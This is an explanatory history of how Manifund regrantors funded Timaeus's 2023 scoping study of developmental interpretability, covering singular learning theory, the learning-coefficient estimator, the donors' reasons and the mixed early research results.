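# How Manifund regrants and donations funded the start of Timaeus in 2023

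## Before the grant: Manifund's regranting programme and the idea of developmental interpretability

Timaeus was a nonprofit research organisation that applied singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It started in 2023 and became part of a larger organisation, Resolution, in 2026. Its founders raised its first funding, $144,650 for a six-month project called "Scoping Developmental Interpretability", in the second half of 2023. They raised it on Manifund, a US charity with a website where people post public requests for project funding. At the time, Manifund had just begun to give money through individuals with delegated budgets, and the founders had just published the research idea they wanted to test.

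### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to another person, the regrantor, who gives it away at their own discretion. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried this on a large scale in 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* argued that large funders do not always know of the best opportunities, and that people closer to the work might. The fund began with 21 regrantors, whose budgets typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars and expired after six months. Staff screened each recommended grant, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest.

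By that June the fund had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for them. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) counted 168 grants and investments so far, worth about $31 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants. Beckstead and colleagues called regranting the model they were "most excited about", since most of the grants went to projects they would not otherwise have known of. These were the staff's own impressions a few months into an experiment, and they planned a more systematic review for the autumn. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund ended with it.

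Manifund adopted the regranting model in mid-2023 with far less money. It had about $2 million to allocate over six months, including $1.5 million from an anonymous donor. Manifund had grown out of Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company that had received $1 million through the Future Fund's regranting. Its first cohort had 14 regrantors with budgets between $50,000 and $400,000. The donor nominated the regrantors with the largest budgets, and Manifund's staff chose those with $50,000 budgets, including themselves. Manifund's regrantors were volunteers, unlike the Future Fund's, who had been paid.

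Donors gave money to Manifold for Charity, the registered nonprofit behind the Manifund site, and assigned it to a regrantor. The regrantor chose a project, usually after talking with the people running it, and wrote an explanation of the grant. Manifund's staff then checked that the grant was legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission, and credited the recipient's account on the site, where the recipient could withdraw the money. Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. Anyone could also post a proposal, and regrantors and ordinary donors could then contribute to it, as on Kickstarter.

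Manifund also published the names of the regrantor and recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's reasons for each grant. The Future Fund had declined to publish its list of regrantors. Manifund argued that openness would let outsiders criticise decisions and give donors a record by which to judge regrantors. Some readers of the launch post worried that it could harm applicants, since one of the first grants helped with a student's medical expenses. Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders.

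Other objections concerned who held the budgets. An anonymous commenter complained that $50,000 had gone to Rachel Weinberg, who built the site and was married to Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen, although Weinberg had no experience of grantmaking. Chen answered that the two of them needed to make real grants to build a good tool for others, and that the main donor knew of the arrangement. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad but argued that the money would otherwise have sat in a bank account. Weinberg also conceded that the cohort came overwhelmingly from the United States, especially the San Francisco Bay Area. The method is limited because the personal networks through which regrantors find obscure projects also favour applicants they already know.

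### Singular learning theory

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, first proposed developmental interpretability in a sketch called the "SLT for Alignment Plan", according to the team's project page on Manifund. Jesse Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had introduced singular learning theory (SLT) to alignment researchers in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics, had co-founded a health-technology startup and had worked under the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger in MATS, a mentoring programme. Gietelink Oldenziel was a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics. Stan van Wingerden, the fourth team member, had also trained as a physicist and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Timaeus dates the planning of the organisation to June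 2023. Murfet stayed at Melbourne until early 2025, when he left academia to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's page *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

In June 2023 the team also ran the Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, for roughly 140 participants online and 40 in person. It opened with a week of introductory lectures, which the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, streamed from its premises (Lin, 2023, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*). The second part took place in Berkeley from 24 June to 2 July. *Singularities against the Singularity*, the organisers' announcement, reserved that week for the mathematics behind the toy model of superposition, a small neural network described below.

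Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, founded SLT to address a failure of classical statistics. Many classical theorems assume that each setting of a model's parameters gives a different model, but neural networks break this assumption. In a common type of network, for example, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the output unchanged. In Filan's *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Murfet called such symmetries the boring case. It is more interesting that different solutions to the same problem have different amounts of this freedom, or degeneracy.

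The learning coefficient, written λ, measures this. Take a solution at a minimum of the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, and consider all nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than some tolerance ε. Call the volume of that set V(ε). As ε goes to zero the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant, and in some cases a logarithmic factor comes in as well. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Watanabe defined it for the whole parameter space, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, for the neighbourhood of a single solution. The founders' early texts often use an older name, the real log canonical threshold or RLCT.

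Suppose a model has one parameter, w. If the loss is w², it stays below ε as long as w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The "volume" is the length of that interval, 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2. At a tolerance of 0.00000001, the second is a hundred times as wide as the first. A lower λ means more room around the solution. It also means a simpler solution, in the sense that locating it takes less information. Each halving of the tolerance requires about λ extra bits.

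In a classical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so twice λ can be read as the number of effective parameters. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* introduces fractional dimensions with the loss w⁴, which has half a parameter by this count. Curvature, the more familiar measure of how broad a minimum is, does not capture these differences. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) compared the two-parameter losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴. Both have zero curvature in every direction at the origin, yet λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

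Watanabe connected this geometry to learning. In Bayesian statistics a learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting and revises it as data come in; the revised distribution is the posterior. The posterior probability of a region of parameter space is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. For a large number of samples n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss per sample of the best solution in the region and log is the natural logarithm. The region with the lowest F has the most probability. The first term rewards accuracy and grows in proportion to n. The second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly, so its relative weight falls as data accumulate.

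Suppose a network can solve a task in two ways. Solution A is simple, with a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5. Solution B is slightly more accurate but far more complex, with a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50.

| Samples (n) | F of solution A | F of solution B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 435.4 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,360.5 | A |
| 48,600 | 4,914.0 | 4,913.6 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 10,057.6 | 9,575.6 | B |

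B overtakes A when its advantage in loss, 0.01n, exceeds its extra complexity penalty, 45 log n, which happens at about 48,600 samples. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on F. The odds shift from nearly 9,000 to 1 for A a thousand samples before the crossing to nearly 9,000 to 1 for B a thousand samples after it, although neither solution has changed. In SLT, this switch of the posterior from one region to another is called a phase transition.

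However, the formula is an approximation for large n and leaves out smaller terms. Murfet told Filan that these terms could in principle prevent the transitions even in toy systems, so whether the transitions occur had to be tested by experiment.

### Developmental interpretability

On 12 July 2023, ten days after the summit, the four published their agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023). Most interpretability research takes a trained network and tries to work out which internal parts do what. The four proposed instead to follow the network through training and understand its structure one phase transition at a time. They took the name from developmental biology, which explains an organism by the steps by which it grows from an embryo.

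They had two motivating examples. The first was the work of Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. These components form within a short window of training, and the model's ability to learn from its prompt improves sharply in the same window. The second example was the toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues, a very small network that has to store more features than it has dimensions and so represents them as overlapping directions. It is very different from a language model, but it is small enough for the team to check the link between SLT and training by hand.

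Another part of the agenda's case for studying phase transitions was convenience. In physics, transitions are easy to spot because measurable quantities change drastically, and worth spotting because large-scale order appears. Hoogland and colleagues also hoped for universality, meaning that networks would acquire similar structures through similar transitions, so findings about one network would carry over to others. Biology depends on a similar regularity, since the organs of all mice fit together in the same way even though every mouse is different. The researchers' working hypothesis was that networks learn enough, though not everything, during transitions.

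John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented that they had undersold their case. He argued that a model changes slowly between transitions, so anyone watching has time to see where its behaviour is heading. At a transition the change is sudden and extrapolation fails, so he considered these the most important moments to detect for safety. This is a better reason to focus on transitions than convenience, because it would hold even if most of a network's structure formed gradually. It assumes that somebody is measuring the right thing, since a slow change gives no warning if nobody tracks it. Hoogland and van Wingerden expected most transitions in larger models to be "hidden", because a new circuit that matters for one task among thousands may barely change the average loss. They hoped that estimates of λ would reveal such changes.

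When asked under the agenda post whether one could see a transition coming, Murfet replied that test performance lags behind the transition and that the RLCT seemed to move sooner, at least in the toy model. Murfet did not know whether it moved soon enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

The agenda's weakest point is the link between the theory and actual training. SLT describes how a probability distribution over all parameter settings shifts as data accumulate. Engineers instead train a single network by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. The worked example above involves no such network. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged the gap but conjectured that most of the sudden changes observed in training are phase transitions in the SLT sense, because the shape of the loss landscape governs both processes. Murfet later told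 Filan that nobody had rigorously justified this step. In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field but listed the same link among the theory's missing pieces. The gap is easy to overlook because many authors use "phase transition" for any S-shaped drop in a loss curve. A commenter on Timaeus's announcement that October asked people to specify whether they meant such a drop or a phase transition in the SLT sense.

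The agenda post also describes how the programme could fail. Transitions might account for only a small share of the important structure, or happen so constantly that nobody could sort the important ones from the rest. Each might involve most of the network, so that researchers would have to interpret the whole network again every time. Or the structures might form in separate transitions that nobody could assemble into an account of the finished model. The team could cite work by other groups against the third possibility, in which networks learned well even when training could adjust them in only a few directions. They had much less evidence against the first, and when they announced Timaeus they described it as the strongest critique they knew: transitions exist, but no one had shown how common they are.

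If developmental interpretability worked, it could at least tell other researchers when a structural change had happened in training and in which weights, so that they knew where to look. Ideally, it would let developers stop a training run as a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness began to form. The near-term plan was much smaller and began with six months of "sanity checks". The team would finish the analysis of the toy model, repeat it for induction heads, and then look for transitions in other networks whose internal structure was already known. The team later asked Manifund's donors to fund this first phase.

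## July to late 2023: the request, the donors and their reasons

### The request

Hoogland posted the request in the second half of July 2023 through Manifund's open call for proposals. The project page describes a six-month study of whether developmental interpretability was a viable approach to alignment research.

The team set itself four tasks. Three came from its published agenda: studying the toy model of superposition, on which it had presented early results at the June summit; studying induction heads; and surveying other models in which researchers had already found circuits (groups of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation). The fourth was a confidential assessment of whether the work might make AI systems more capable.

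The survey was the most ambitious part. For each model, the team would look for transitions in the training loss, the test loss, the RLCT and the singular fluctuation. The singular fluctuation, also from Watanabe's theory, governs the gap between training and test error. The team would then sort the weights at each transition into control variables and state variables. These terms come from the study of sudden change in physical systems, where a slow shift in a control variable can make a state variable jump. Finally, the team would examine the network at the transition with ordinary interpretability methods and compare the result with the circuits known from the end of training.

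That comparison would test the agenda directly. If known circuits regularly appeared at transitions, researchers could find circuits by watching for transitions. If many circuits formed without one, the agenda's critics would be right that transitions account for only a small part of what a network learns. The team could check its answers against known circuits, but a success with them would be limited evidence about other circuits. The circuits found by 2023 may have been the easiest to notice, and those may also be the most likely to form abruptly.

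The team measured its output in papers, which it would submit to machine learning conferences or academic journals. At the end, it expected to have a clear idea of whether the agenda "has legs". Elsewhere on the page, it more confidently expected to gather enough evidence "to confirm that DevInterp is a viable research program", to produce concrete new alignment techniques within two years, and to see the field become a main branch of technical alignment research. The stated goals included no result that would make the team give up, such as finding visible transitions in less than a set share of known circuits. Without such a threshold, the people who had proposed the idea would also decide whether it had succeeded.

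The team cited the summit, more than 30 hours of recorded lectures and about 200 pages of lecture notes that it planned to release soon as evidence of its record. Murfet had published dozens of articles in fields from algebraic geometry to machine learning, and had founded metauni, an online learning community whose seminars had led to the original plan. The team also had a shortlist of outside researchers to hire. Its record was strongest in mathematics and organising people. The only work on phase transitions in neural networks that it could cite was its preliminary work on the toy model.

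When asked how the project could do harm, the team answered that any interpretability research might accidentally accelerate AI capabilities. A method that shows how a network acquires an ability could also help engineers build networks that acquire it faster. The team would not describe the specific ways it thought this could happen. It considered the risk quite low for the next year but was less confident about the longer term, so the proposal included a fellowship for someone to study the question. Secrecy makes sense for this kind of risk, but it meant that donors could not check the team's estimate.

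No other funder had yet committed money. The team had sent similar but broader applications to Lightspeed, a fast grant programme, and to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a larger funder.

### The money

Rachel Weinberg, the regrantor who had built the site, acted first. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, a newsletter from around the start of August, describes Weinberg as excited about the project and looking for a way to draw in other regrantors. Manifund had noticed some "funding chicken" among regrantors, in which each tended to wait for another to pay for a project that several of them liked.

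Weinberg considered setting up a dominant assurance contract, which the economist Alex Tabarrok invented in 1998 for this kind of problem. An organiser sets a funding target and people pledge money towards it. The project goes ahead if the pledges reach the target; otherwise, the backers get their money back with a bonus from the organiser. With a target of $125,000 and a bonus of 5%, a regrantor who pledges $10,000 will either see the project funded or get $10,500 back, and so has little reason to wait. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem*, an online explainer, presents the contracts as a promising answer to free-riding and criticises the fact that no one is using them.

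Weinberg did not use one either. Instead, she offered to match contributions at 10%, and Evan Hubinger took up the offer. A match is simpler to run, but it doesn't protect donors if the project misses its target. The match was also small, since $100,000 from Hubinger would bring in only $10,000 more. Hubinger already knew the team, so it is hard to tell whether the match affected his decision.

Hubinger gave $100,000, according to Manifund's review of 2023, and the other regrantors all contributed after him. His grant, Weinberg's first contribution and perhaps some small donations probably make up most of the $112,000 that the newsletter reported.

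Marcus Abramovitch then added $10,000 to get the project "across the $125k threshold", which a gift of that size could do only if the project had already raised about $115,000. The money came from a second $50,000 that Manifund had just added to Abramovitch's budget as a reward for earlier grants. But the recorded contributions without Ryan Kidd's come to $124,650, so the project seems to have been $350 short until Kidd gave.

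Kidd became a regrantor that summer, and this $20,000 was the first regrant from a $50,000 budget. It probably came some weeks after the others, because Kidd already mentioned the launch of Timaeus and a recent meeting with Murfet at the EAGxAustralia conference. A later fundraising post (Manifund, 2026) dates all four regrants to August 2023, which fits Hubinger's contribution better than Kidd's.

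The four regrants came to $143,200, according to *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), a Manifund staff member's review of past grants. That figure and the total of $144,650 give the following split, in approximate order of giving.

| Donor | Amount | Share of total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | $100,000 | 69% | Reported, possibly rounded |
| Rachel Weinberg | $13,200 | 9% | Inferred by subtraction |
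| Marcus Abramovitch | $10,000 | 7% | Reported |
| Ryan Kidd | $20,000 | 14% | Reported |
| Other donors | $1,450 | 1% | Inferred by subtraction |

The general public therefore played almost no part, although the site worked like a crowdfunding platform. An anonymous donor had paid for the regrantors' large budgets, including Hubinger's. Manifund paid for the small ones, mainly out of a general support grant from SFF, according to Manifund's review. Some of the $43,200 from Weinberg, Abramovitch and Kidd therefore probably came from SFF, and it reached the team before SFF had made a direct grant to it.

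### The donors' reasons

Hubinger worked at the AI company Anthropic, had mentored Hoogland in MATS and knew the work of others on the team. In his explanation of the grant, which Manifund later quoted, he called the team "quite capable of tackling this problem" and said he was excited about singular learning theory. His opinion counted for more than the other donors' because he gave more than two-thirds of the money and knew the applicants best.

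Manifund's accounts differ slightly on what Hubinger's connection to Hoogland contributed. The review presents the grant as an example of regrantors finding opportunities through professional contacts, but according to the newsletter, Hoogland applied through the open call. Hubinger may have known of the plan beforehand. But anyone who read the site could have found the project, and knowing Hoogland was more useful to Hubinger for judging it than for finding it.

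Abramovitch ran a cryptocurrency trading fund and had been a professional poker player and a doctoral student in chemistry. Abramovitch wanted a range of approaches to interpretability, and thought that if singular learning theory turned out to have merit, a large body of knowledge from physics and chemistry would apply directly. Abramovitch's other reasons were that the researchers were cheap for what they could do, that the project would bring Murfet into the field, and that it might grow into a company or a nonprofit. Abramovitch also praised Hoogland's ability to explain ideas and called van Wingerden very smart.

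Abramovitch wrote of the theory itself, "I'm not equipped to judge", and was also concerned that the team did not seem to have thought through what it would do if the project succeeded. Abramovitch chose $10,000 to show significant support while keeping money for two other grants. Abramovitch also declared a conflict of interest, having been thinking of hiring van Wingerden as a consultant. Abramovitch pointed out that the grant probably ran against this business interest, since van Wingerden would presumably have less time for consulting if funded.

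Kidd, who co-directed MATS and had a doctorate in physics, gave the fullest explanation. He considered developmental interpretability promising and relatively underexplored, and hoped it could eventually help researchers predict and steer dangerous capabilities such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Hoogland had made a strong impression in the winter 2022–23 MATS cohort with his research and the way he took criticism. Kidd also cited the support of Hubinger and of David Krueger, an academic AI safety researcher.

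Other reasons concerned the field as a whole. Kidd had met many physicists and mathematicians who wanted to work on AI safety but had no obvious way in, and this agenda could use their skills. Australia had produced many good researchers but had no dedicated AI safety organisation, and Murfet wanted to build the country's first academic AI safety laboratory in Melbourne.

Hoogland and Murfet had told Kidd that they needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant. Kidd found SFF and Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, more reluctant or at least slower than Manifund and Lightspeed. The $20,000 would reduce some of the strain on the founders and let them produce exploratory results sooner.

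Kidd had read several of the team's posts and watched several talks but still did not "entirely grasp the research direction". More study might have helped, but Kidd felt confident enough to recommend $20,000 without it. Hoogland was young to run a research organisation and Murfet was new to AI safety. The University of Melbourne might also prove unsupportive, although Kidd thought other institutions could host the staff if necessary.

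Kidd based the amount on Hoogland's quoted price of $40,000 per paper, or roughly one year of a research assistant's time. He paid for half a paper and invited other regrantors to pay for the rest. At that price, the full $144,650 would have paid for three or four papers and left nothing for the capabilities fellowship. One assistant would have needed twice the length of the project to finish a single paper. The promised survey of many models was therefore ambitious for the budget.

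Neither Abramovitch nor Kidd listed the risk of accelerating AI capabilities among their reservations, though Kidd raised it when making later grants to a training course and to an incubator for AI safety organisations. The Timaeus applicants had mentioned the risk themselves and kept the details secret, so a donor had more reason than usual to ask about it.

### Judging people and judging the theory

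Two of the four regrantors thus supported a mathematical research programme while admitting that they could not fully assess the mathematics. Abramovitch's stated policy, set out on a profile page, was to support smart and capable people in one's network even without enough knowledge to assess their research. Abramovitch described another grant that summer as more a bet on the people than on the project. Manifund (2025) later gave its regrantors the same advice: "Fund people, not projects".

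There is a good argument for relying on a former mentor's judgment of the team when funding a scoping study. Few people outside the team could have evaluated singular learning theory as a tool for alignment in July 2023, and the experiments that would test it did not yet exist. Donors needed to know whether these people could run the experiments competently and report them clearly, and a former mentor is well placed to judge that. Richardson argued that regranting helps donors in this way, because they can see that Hubinger is an expert but don't have his knowledge of promising researchers. Richardson, who also claimed no inside view of the theory, added that the agenda itself was novel, that the founders had explained it in detail, and that it could matter a great deal even if the strong version was unlikely to be true.

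Knowing a team helps a donor much less in judging whether its question deserves the money more than other questions do. It also doesn't make up for the lack of a standard for failure, because able and honest researchers can still judge their own idea too generously.

The regrantors did not make four separate assessments, so their number adds less support than it might seem to. Richardson treated the participation of several regrantors as further evidence that a proposal deserved funding, and cited Timaeus as an example. But Kidd relied partly on Hubinger's endorsement, and Manifund wrote in a 2026 post that both Weinberg and Kidd had added money on the basis of Hubinger's funding and endorsement. This is only partly right for Weinberg, who made her matching offer before Hubinger made his grant. Much of the case for funding came from one person's opinion of a former student, and the most technical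 part of the proposal received the least outside scrutiny.

MATS linked several of the people involved. Hubinger mentored there and gave the programme money from his regranting budget, and Kidd helped to run it. Kidd disclosed that Hoogland was a former MATS scholar but did not consider this a conflict of interest. He was more cautious in the later grant to the incubator, where he disclosed a similar tie and explained that it might matter because funders may judge MATS by what its alumni achieve. That reason applied equally to Hoogland. Kidd explained his grant to Timaeus openly and it was fairly small, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism, but MATS stood to gain if Timaeus did well.

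Adam Gleave also made a $10,500 grant through Manifund in 2023, for introductory material on singular learning theory. It followed the same pattern, as Gleave had mentored the recipient and still worked with him. He also argued that so many alignment researchers had become interested in the theory that a good introduction would save them time, whether or not the theory was right.

The founders announced Timaeus on 22 October 2023 as an AI safety research organisation that would begin with singular learning theory and developmental interpretability. A six-month scoping study starting with the first regrants would have run until about February 2024, so Timaeus opened well before the study could have finished. The founders had been planning the organisation since June, and they needed an institution to hire staff and apply for larger grants. But Timaeus's future now depended partly on a favourable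 answer to the question that Manifund's regrantors had paid them to investigate. The new field held its first conference in November.

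## 2023 to 2026: what the research found and how it has held up

The team needed a way to measure λ inside a network before it could look for transitions there. Mathematicians have worked out exact values for only a few kinds of model. In August 2023 Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei of the University of Melbourne proposed an estimator, and by February 2024 three more papers had tested or used it.

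### Measuring λ

The estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of sampled nearby parameters − loss at the solution), with β = 1/log n

where n is the number of training samples. It measures how much worse a trained network gets when its weights are disturbed. If a solution is simple, many disturbances make no difference and the loss barely rises.

Lau and colleagues sample nearby parameters with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from the trained weights, each step uses a small batch of data to move the weights slightly downhill on the loss, pulls them back towards the trained weights with a strength the researcher sets, and adds random noise. The researcher discards the early steps, averages the losses from the rest, subtracts the trained network's loss and multiplies the difference by nβ.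 Each step takes about as much compute as a step of training.

The factor β flattens the posterior, so the samples spread out further. Watanabe had proved that at β = 1/log n, the average of n times the loss matches the free energy to leading order. Since the free energy is roughly nL + λ log n, subtracting nL and dividing by log n leaves λ. For the one-parameter losses from earlier, if the pull is negligible, the sampled losses average 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/4.

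The first version of the paper recovered known values only in toy models with two parameters. Its estimates for networks of about 2 million parameters were stable, but stable estimates can still be wrong, and using small batches had removed the theoretical guarantee. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) therefore tested the estimator on deep linear networks. These networks only multiply their input by a series of matrices, and a recent theorem gives their exact learning coefficients. Across many randomly generated networks with up to 100 million parameters, the estimates closely followed the theoretical values. In a small nonlinear network, the estimator also agreed with a slower method that uses all the data at every step.

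This was good evidence that the sampler can handle large numbers of parameters. It was weaker evidence about language models, which are nonlinear and whose true LLCs are unknown. Furman and Lau thought the accuracy of estimates for such models could not be checked without new mathematics. Researchers can still compare the estimates with each other. Lau and colleagues did this for an image classifier in a later version of their paper. Training settings known to favour simpler solutions, such as a higher learning rate, gave lower LLCs and better test accuracy.

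### Polygons in the toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) presents the analysis that the team had previewed at the June summit. Its main case is a network that compresses six features into two dimensions. Each feature becomes an arrow in the plane, and the tips of the arrows tend to form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the six features, with a loss of 0.069 and λ = 7. A hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.048 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher because it constrains three more parameters, each of which adds 0.5.

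Chen and colleagues distinguished the phase transitions of SLT, which they called Bayesian, from dynamical transitions. In a dynamical transition, a single training run leaves one critical point of the loss, which usually appears as a plateau, and then approaches another.

They found both. When they sampled the posterior at different values of n, most of the probability moved from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 samples, close to the 600 or so that the free energy formula predicted. In ordinary training, the loss plateaued at levels matching the polygons they had classified, and the estimated λ rose each time the loss dropped.

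But the two sets of transitions did not match. Chen and colleagues never saw a training run go from the pentagon to the hexagon. The runs moved mainly between variants of a four-sided figure, and some went on to a pentagon. They proposed a looser connection, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", under which every transition in training has a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. It also used the free energy formula at small sample sizes, where it is less reliable.

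Timaeus launched later that month. The commenter who asked for a stricter use of "phase transition" doubted that anyone had found one outside toy models. Many larger networks have S-shaped loss curves, but these can have causes other than a phase transition. For example, if a circuit has two parts that are useful only together, each improves slowly while the other is weak, and then both speed up. The loss then falls in an S-shape without any switch between minima. The commenter thought this probably explained induction heads.

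One of the researchers agreed that no Bayesian transition had been established in a realistic network, but replied that it was reasonable to be fairly confident they existed. The researcher also suggested looking for them by estimating λ before and after a transition. With enough data, the main requirement is that λ be higher afterward.

### Stages in two transformers

In February 2024, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues reported the results for induction heads in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They studied two small transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. One was a language model (LM) with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression (LR). Each of its prompts contained example inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output.

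Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training and drew a boundary wherever its curve briefly flattened. This split each run into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | Change found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the current token alone |
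| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Uses the position of tokens; learns common short phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Forms components that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and learns from its prompt |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | None |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Makes the best guess that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples in the prompt |
| LR3 and LR4 | 40,000–320,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights fall to zero |
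| LR5 | After 320,000 | None |

They used separate measurements to link each stage to a behaviour. For LM1, they compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the data, and the match was closest at about the end of the stage. For LM2, they removed the position information, which began to hurt the model only in that stage. For LM3 and LM4, they scored how strongly each attention head attended to the previous token or behaved as an induction head. In the regression model, the predictions shrank almost to zero during LR1, and zero is the best guess without knowing the rule.

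The method needed no definition of an induction head to find the period in which induction heads form, and it divided runs with different random seeds in similar ways. Measures of curvature did not show the same clear boundaries in the regression model. However, Hoogland and colleagues looked for behavioural changes after drawing the boundaries, and found none in two of the ten stages. They also showed only that the two kinds of change coincided, and called for work on whether one causes the other.

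The stages were gradual, despite the expectation in the 2023 proposal that sharp transitions would dominate. LR2 lasted 39,000 steps. The heads of the future induction circuit began to work together during LM2, before this was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Hoogland and colleagues expected that changes might be more gradual in larger models than in the toy model.

The estimated LLC also fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4. By the test suggested under the launch post, these stages do not qualify as Bayesian transitions of the usual kind. Hoogland and colleagues pointed out that a lower λ at the same loss would still reduce the free energy. But the formula's two main terms would favor such a solution at every sample size, so adding data would not trigger a switch to it. They left the explanation for these decreases as an open problem. LM3 is an awkward exception because the induction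 circuit, one of the agenda's two motivating examples, starts to form in that stage.

In a progress report in early 2024, Timaeus wrote that it had "validated the basic premises" of its research agenda. It considered the stages consistent with Bayesian phase transitions but conceded that they were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, and it adopted the term "developmental stages" from biology. It no longer predicted that all structure forms in such stages, but it expected enough important structure to do so for the programme to be viable.

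That was too generous, because the team had shown only that the LLC could reveal meaningful periods in the training of two small models. It had not measured what share of a network's structure forms in such periods, which was the main uncertainty at the start. The method cannot easily measure this share, since it detects only changes large enough to move the LLC of the whole network. The slower stages also weaken Wentworth's argument that transitions matter because extrapolation fails across them. A better case for the programme after 2024 is that the LLC can reveal slow changes that don't show up in the loss.

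Kosoy's review of the agenda supports a shift of this kind. Kosoy doubted that phase transitions should be the central object of study, because singular learning theory might explain how networks generalise whether or not they learn in transitions. Kosoy thought explaining generalisation was more important for alignment, since developers need to know when a system's training will carry over correctly to new situations.

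Kosoy also had two reservations about the theory. It lacks a link to practical training, which matters because ideal Bayesian inference takes too much computation, and it doesn't explain what makes neural networks special among the many models with the same kind of degeneracy. Kosoy thought it would become the theory for understanding deep learning if researchers filled these gaps. The four early papers filled neither. Chen and colleagues came closest to filling the first, in a network small enough that its solutions could be classified by hand.

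### What the grant paid for

Manifund's money could have paid for little of the work on the first two papers. The estimator came from Melbourne and appeared in the same month as most of the regrants. The toy-model paper also came mainly from Melbourne, and its acknowledgements list an Australian Research Council award and a gift from Google. Timaeus said that the first two papers on its list, presumably these, were mostly or entirely finished before its launch in October.

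The grant probably paid for part of the transformer study, because Hoogland and George Wang, a research assistant at Timaeus, led the experiments, and Timaeus named the Manifund grant as its funding when it launched. But the study's acknowledgements list the AI Futures Fellowship, Lightspeed Grants, private sponsors and free computing from Google, not Manifund. The idea of using the LLC to divide up training was Murfet's. Furman was also a research assistant at Timaeus, but acknowledged support from the Long-Term Future Fund, another funder of AI safety work. This is not enough information to work out Manifund's share of either paper.

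The division of labour makes it even harder to assign credit. In AXRP episode 38.2, from 2024, Hoogland told Filan that Murfet and his students concentrated on theory while Timaeus ran experiments and tried to scale up the tools. The grant therefore funded work that depended heavily on a university group with its own funding.

Results on the four tasks of 2023 were mixed. The team and its collaborators completed the toy-model analysis and studied induction heads. They did not publish the promised survey of models with known circuits, which would have been the most direct test of the agenda. The regression model was a second setting, but the team interpreted it as it went along and had no established circuit to compare it with. The closest to another test case was a study of modular addition by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob, who found that the LLC rose cleanly with the size of the task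 a network had to memorise.

Timaeus's progress report does not mention the fourth task, the confidential assessment of capabilities risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone completed it.

### Billions of parameters

The team then looked inside the network. Researchers can freeze most of the weights and estimate the LLC of a single attention head, or measure it on a particular kind of data, such as computer code. Hoogland told Filan that different types of head had recognisably different LLC curves over training. This helped the team find a circuit that matches nested brackets, in the same 3-million-parameter language model. They used the estimates to decide where to look, then confirmed the circuit by disabling heads.

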